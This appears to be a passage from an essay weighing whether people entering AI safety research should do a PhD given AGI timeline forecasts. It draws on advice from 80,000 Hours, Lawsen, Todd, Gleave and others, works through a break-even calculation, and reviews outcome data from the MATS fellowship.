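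Todd thought younger people should generally plan for somewhat slower scenarios and build career capital, because a student who has just started university may not graduate before 2029. He guessed that someone who had spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. A PhD would be consistent with that reasoning, but Todd never mentioned one. For people who wanted to move into AI safety, he recommended a crash course, conversations with people in the field, a project to show employers, and applications for jobs or for fellowships lasting three months to two years. If that didn't work, they could spend a year or two learning a useful skill in another job.

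An adviser at 80,000 Hours gave similar advice in a post that month. The adviser thought that efficient, driven people from many backgrounds could make the move within three months, but didn't say what share do, and warned that some would need an intermediate job first. The post recommends courses, fellowships, side projects and publishing one's work, but not a degree. Almost 40 AI safety organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours had strongly encouraged applicants to make their work public. Employers who can inspect someone's work need credentials less.

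Graduate school does appear in the online career guide. The main example in a chapter of 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, as it stood in June 2026, is Bilal Chughtai, who quit a cosmology PhD after one week. He took a programming job, studied machine learning on the side and did a series of fellowships. In less time than the PhD would have taken, he joined DeepMind to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. Several years after quitting, he applied for PhDs again, this time in machine learning.

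The chapter is harsher about doctorates than Batty was. It says most American PhD students take more than seven years and many never finish, and it cites a survey in *Nature* in which 41% of graduate students had at least moderate anxiety and 39% had at least moderate depression. Those rates are far higher than the ones the Swedish teams found in health records. But 80,000 Hours also says that a PhD is still necessary in many careers and, used well, can be like "a multi-year research retreat". It advises readers to compare programmes by their usefulness for long-term plans, personal fit and back-up options, ideally after a year or two of exploring. It adds that a one- or two-year master's in a quantitative subject can be "even more attractive".

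The guide's section on graduate school doesn't mention AI timelines, although they make a large difference to this advice. Someone who graduated in 2026, explored for a year or two and then spent five years on a machine learning PhD would finish in 2032 or 2033. That is too late in Todd's fastest scenario, and in the middle one it is around or a little after the time AI research becomes automated. They would have a long research career before that point only in the slowest scenario.

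## Critics and defenders of the PhD route, 2023 to 2026

Most critics of the PhD route object to the advice in general and rarely mention Batty's 2017 page. Some think a PhD takes too long when AI is moving this fast. Others doubt that it is good training for safety research at all.

### What a six-year delay costs

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, tried to quantify the lost time. Lawsen started with a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, taken from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. AGI roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The median forecast was July 2027, with a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, then about six years away, and a 9% chance that it already had.

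Excluding the 9% leaves 91%, and 41 is 45% of 91. So if work done after AGI is worthless, someone who delays a career by six years keeps 45% of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if it made the person a bit more than twice as effective.

Lawsen thought even this overstated the downside of a PhD. Work done after AGI probably has some value. PhD students also do research, so the degree is closer to an entry-level research job than to six more years of school, at least once any classes are over. Lawsen cited Alex Turner's thesis and a recent paper by Collin Burns, who was only in the second year of a PhD. People who skip the degree often spend their first couple of years learning the basics anyway.

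Another reason to think 45% is too low is that the calculation treats a career's value as a single amount that AGI either cancels or leaves intact. If the value instead builds up year by year, 45% is right only if the chance of AGI stays the same every year, which would leave less than a 3% chance of AGI arriving after 2050. The forecast put that chance at 11%, so some people who finished a PhD would have had decades to use it.

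Most of Lawsen's caveats were reasons against doing a PhD. If the forecast was unreliable, very early dates might also be more likely than it implied. The most advanced models are harder to study at universities than at companies, and a student may not get to work on anything relevant to alignment. Lawsen thought it was a mistake to start a PhD without first checking whether one could go straight into the job. But Lawsen expected personal fit to matter much more than any of this, a conclusion that the 2023 review adopted four months later.

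Tristan Cook, who replied under the post, agreed about fit but disagreed with the conclusion. Cook argued that most estimates of when AGI would arrive had moved earlier, so fewer people should probably be doing PhDs, and those who did should be better suited to them. Cook also suspected that the post would nudge people towards the degree. Lawsen answered that deciding what share of a community should do PhDs is usually a poor way to allocate talent, but admitted to not having argued for that claim. The answer seems to miss Cook's point. If having less time before AGI makes a PhD less valuable, some people who were on the borderline should now decide against one, and they can work that out for themselves.

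Benjamin Todd thought Lawsen's sum understated the urgency because it gave a year of work the same value whenever it happened. The AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year, and each person's contribution matters more while the field is small. Todd guessed that growth would still be 10 to 20% or more when the danger arrived, which could make a year's work now worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year's work a decade later. (Growth of 10 to 20% compounds to a factor of between 2.6 and 6.2 over ten years, so a factor of 10 requires faster growth for part of the decade.) Research also has steps that people can't do in parallel, so a hundred people working for one year achieve much less than ten people working for ten.

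Lawsen accepted that this belonged in the model but listed opposing considerations: researchers working just before AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like, research leads may become more useful as the field fills up with juniors who need direction, and a PhD mostly replaces the least productive years of a career. Todd agreed that some work could become more valuable closer to AGI. Nobody in the exchange tried to add up these effects, and Todd said their size was hard to estimate.

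I expect a prospective student to care most about Lawsen's point about replacing junior years, which holds only if a PhD teaches about as much as the same years in a job.

Leike had recommended the PhD in 2018, but by 2023, when he was at OpenAI, he had changed his mind. He said in an interview that people didn't need a PhD to work on alignment and that anyone thinking of starting one might not have much time. "You should just go work on the problem now," he added. A forum reader cited the interview against 80,000 Hours' older advice.

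### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters still disagree about how much time is left, partly because they are predicting different things. Lee (2026) compared three forecasts in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives 2028 for an automated coder, an AI that can take over the coding at an AI company. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute has a median of 2050, but for a more demanding milestone, AI that beats top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of a person.

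Ryan Kidd co-directs MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he used a Metaculus median of mid-2033 for AGI, with about a 20% chance by 2028. A student who applies in December 2026 and starts the following autumn would finish a five-year PhD in 2032, well after Kokotajlo's date and only about a year before the median Kidd used.

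The later dates probably deserve less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with the best records in geopolitical prediction, had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd. But 18 months is a short test for a forecast about 2050. The evidence for the early dates is weak too. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) predicts when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating from how much AI already speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimate of that speedup was a factor of two, but the evidence ran from 1.04, at the bottom of one study's range, to 4, in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

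### How much better a PhD has to make someone

As a made-up example, suppose AGI arrives T years after someone starts a five-year PhD, and work done after it arrives has no value. Without the PhD, the person produces one unit of useful research a year, or T units in total. With it, they produce a fraction p of that yearly amount for five years, or 5p units, and then have T − 5 years left. For the two routes to produce the same total, the PhD must multiply their later yearly output by (T − 5p)/(T − 5).

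| Years until AGI (T) | PhD research has no value (p = 0) | Half the normal value (p = 0.5) | 80% of the normal value (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.00 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 1.83 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

With 20 years left, almost any improvement in productivity justifies the degree. With six years left, a student whose PhD research is half as useful as normal work has to emerge three and a half times as productive, which is difficult. The comparison is with what the same person would have achieved in a job, so the required improvement is even larger if that job comes with a very good mentor.

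The table helps explain why Lawsen and Todd could both sound right. Todd agreed that shortening someone's median from 25 years to 20 wouldn't matter much, but argued that the chance of having less than ten years could matter a great deal. The required improvement rises steeply once T falls below ten.

Nobody knows T, and planning around the median can mislead. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 4, 7 or 25 years, and p is 0.5. For the median of 7 years, the formula gives a required improvement of 2.25. Averaging output over all three cases lowers it to about 1.3, because a graduate has 20 years to benefit if AGI takes 25. Todd also thought people should act as if timelines were shorter than they believed, since the community can do more good if AGI comes soon. Weighting the 4-, 7- and 25-year cases at 70%, 15% and 15% raises the figure to about 1.65.

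### Whether a PhD trains good researchers

Adam Gleave, an outside reader of the 2023 review, believes the improvement is large for people who want to be research leads. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan make this argument in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), which mostly gives Gleave's opinions.

Testing a research idea can easily take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell in one meeting whether it is promising and explain why. A student who brings a new idea every week therefore gets far more practice than someone who has to wait for results. Students also get three to five years of funding, which Gleave considers long enough to try two or more ambitious research agendas, and with a hands-off supervisor they can work on almost anything.

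Gleave thinks the alternatives usually teach this less well. Engineers in industry learn to carry out research faster than PhD students do, but their managers often set the agenda. Independent researchers are free to choose their own work but usually have no mentor, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. One independent researcher who replied to Lawsen had avoided a PhD partly because of the pay. The researcher now found it hard to learn rigour and publish papers without one, but still considered the choice worthwhile.

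Gleave's claim is narrower than the title suggests, since Gleave accepts that most jobs in AI safety don't require a PhD and that an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. Gleave also says that PhDs do little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety. Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes around five years, which looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years and much better if it is ten years away.

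One commenter pointed out that "within 10 years" can also mean next year. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future, and that if a PhD tripled the quality of someone's research, it could justify spending half the available time on it. In the illustration above, a threefold improvement would be enough to justify the PhD with seven years left, at p = 0.5. But the commenter offered three only as a plausible figure, and nobody in the discussion had measured the actual improvement.

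One commenter objected more harshly that many PhDs teach bad research methods. The commenter said some laboratories reward fraud, encourage writing meant to sound clever, and make students possessive about ideas, and that almost any other job would be better preparation for someone who could only get a supervisor in such a laboratory.

Gleave agreed that such laboratories exist and told applicants to read a supervisor's work closely before accepting an offer. But Gleave argued that even a mediocre PhD teaches useful habits, such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating experiments with different random seeds, and reporting confidence intervals. Gleave often found these missing from safety research by people without a PhD or close mentoring. Students can also learn from postdocs, classmates and peer reviewers. Most people Gleave knew with flawed supervisors became fine researchers,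 though Gleave conceded that selection at admission might explain much of this.

That concession applies to the whole argument. Gleave says that most research leads at industry laboratories "seem to have PhDs", which is an impression, like the 2023 review's "vast majority". An older comment on the Effective Altruism Forum gives numbers, mostly from staff pages and LinkedIn. According to the comment, one in eight research staff at Redwood Research had started a PhD, as had five of 11 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and half at the Alignment Research Center. But those figures cover all research staff, include people who never finished, and come from very small teams, so they can't show how many leads have the degree, let alone whether it made them leads.

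### Starting a PhD while AI learns to do research

In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Phillip Isola (2026), who runs a laboratory at MIT, addresses students who are anxious about starting a PhD just as AI is taking over parts of research. Isola argues that the degree suits a changing world because a student's job is to find the frontier of knowledge and move with it. Isola also argues that people will still need experts who understand the subject deeply, perhaps especially if machines become smarter than humans, and that becoming an expert will take nearly as long as before. Students can also influence the future, in Isola's view, by working in public while the leading companies work in secret. Isola thinks that, if all else fails, "for the love of the game" is reason enough to do a PhD.

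Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, described a graduate student who expected AGI in about three years in his 2025 talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*. Later in the same conversation, the student talked about finishing a PhD in a couple of years, doing a postdoc and then looking for a faculty job. Sohl-Dickstein objected that the student was planning a life as if the forecast were false. He gave the talk again at a workshop in April 2026 and at Stanford that June.

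In the Stanford version, which Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026) abridges in Chinese, he warned that a researcher could spend two years on an advance that someone else then beats with a single prompt. He recommended focused projects with collaborators, and listed AI safety among the fields worth entering. He also argued that when every career is risky, the traditional safe choice may give up rewards without being much safer. That argument counts against doing a PhD for a stable academic career, but not against doing one that lets a student pursue the AI safety research they most want to do.

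The two sides disagree more seriously about exploration. Isola sees the freedom to change direction as the beauty of a PhD, and Gleave thinks open-ended research is how people learn to lead. In 2025 Sohl-Dickstein said that rapid progress discourages open-ended exploration, a conclusion he called "horrifying" but probably true. If he is right, a student may have to choose between projects that teach the most and projects that will still matter when finished.

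### Fellowships as an alternative

Fellowships last a few months and offer some of the mentoring of a PhD. MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley or London, and covers their housing, meals and travel. Mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several nonprofits. More than 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months get one. In August 2026, MATS had 631 alumni and reported that 75% of those who had finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security.

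"Working in AI safety" can include independent research as well as employment. Richards summarised a 2024 survey in which 78% of the 72 alumni who replied were working on alignment, but only 49% had a job or internship in it. The other 29% were doing independent research, the option Gleave warns about. Fewer than half of the alumni replied. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covered people who stayed on after the main programme. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but 17% had no job and only 6% were at technical safety organisations. Another 22% were doing PhDs, so for some people a fellowship was a step towards the degree.

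These figures can't separate what fellows learned from how good they already were. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Kidd said that about 15% of MATS fellows already had PhDs and that fellows with research experience did much better on average. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 32 named research or technical skills, but 30 named a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor.

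In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, some of whom said that three-month projects were often too short to show who could work independently. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, and expected AI to reduce the need for junior technical work within two to five years. They wanted people with good research judgement, which Gleave hopes a PhD will teach. But they put little weight on ordinary academic references and much more on recommendations from safety researchers they knew. Kidd, whose own organisation offers the shorter route, thought many people should stay in academia and get a PhD.

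In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, Bilal Chughtai (2024) suggested applying for a PhD before deciding whether to do one. The advice was mainly for people who had finished a programme such as MATS and had no firm plans. Applying takes a few days to a few weeks, and each application costs about $80. Successful applicants have most of a year to look for something better before the course starts, while those who don't apply have to wait another year for the chance.

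Students can also leave after they start, though Chughtai warned that this might upset a supervisor and make academics warier of people from the safety community. He thought a PhD was usually better than independent research because it came with steadier funding, an adviser and collaborators. He took no position on whether it was better than a good job. Chughtai had applied the year before while unsure about doing a PhD, and received a few good offers. By late 2024 he was excited about doing one but still wasn't certain he would.
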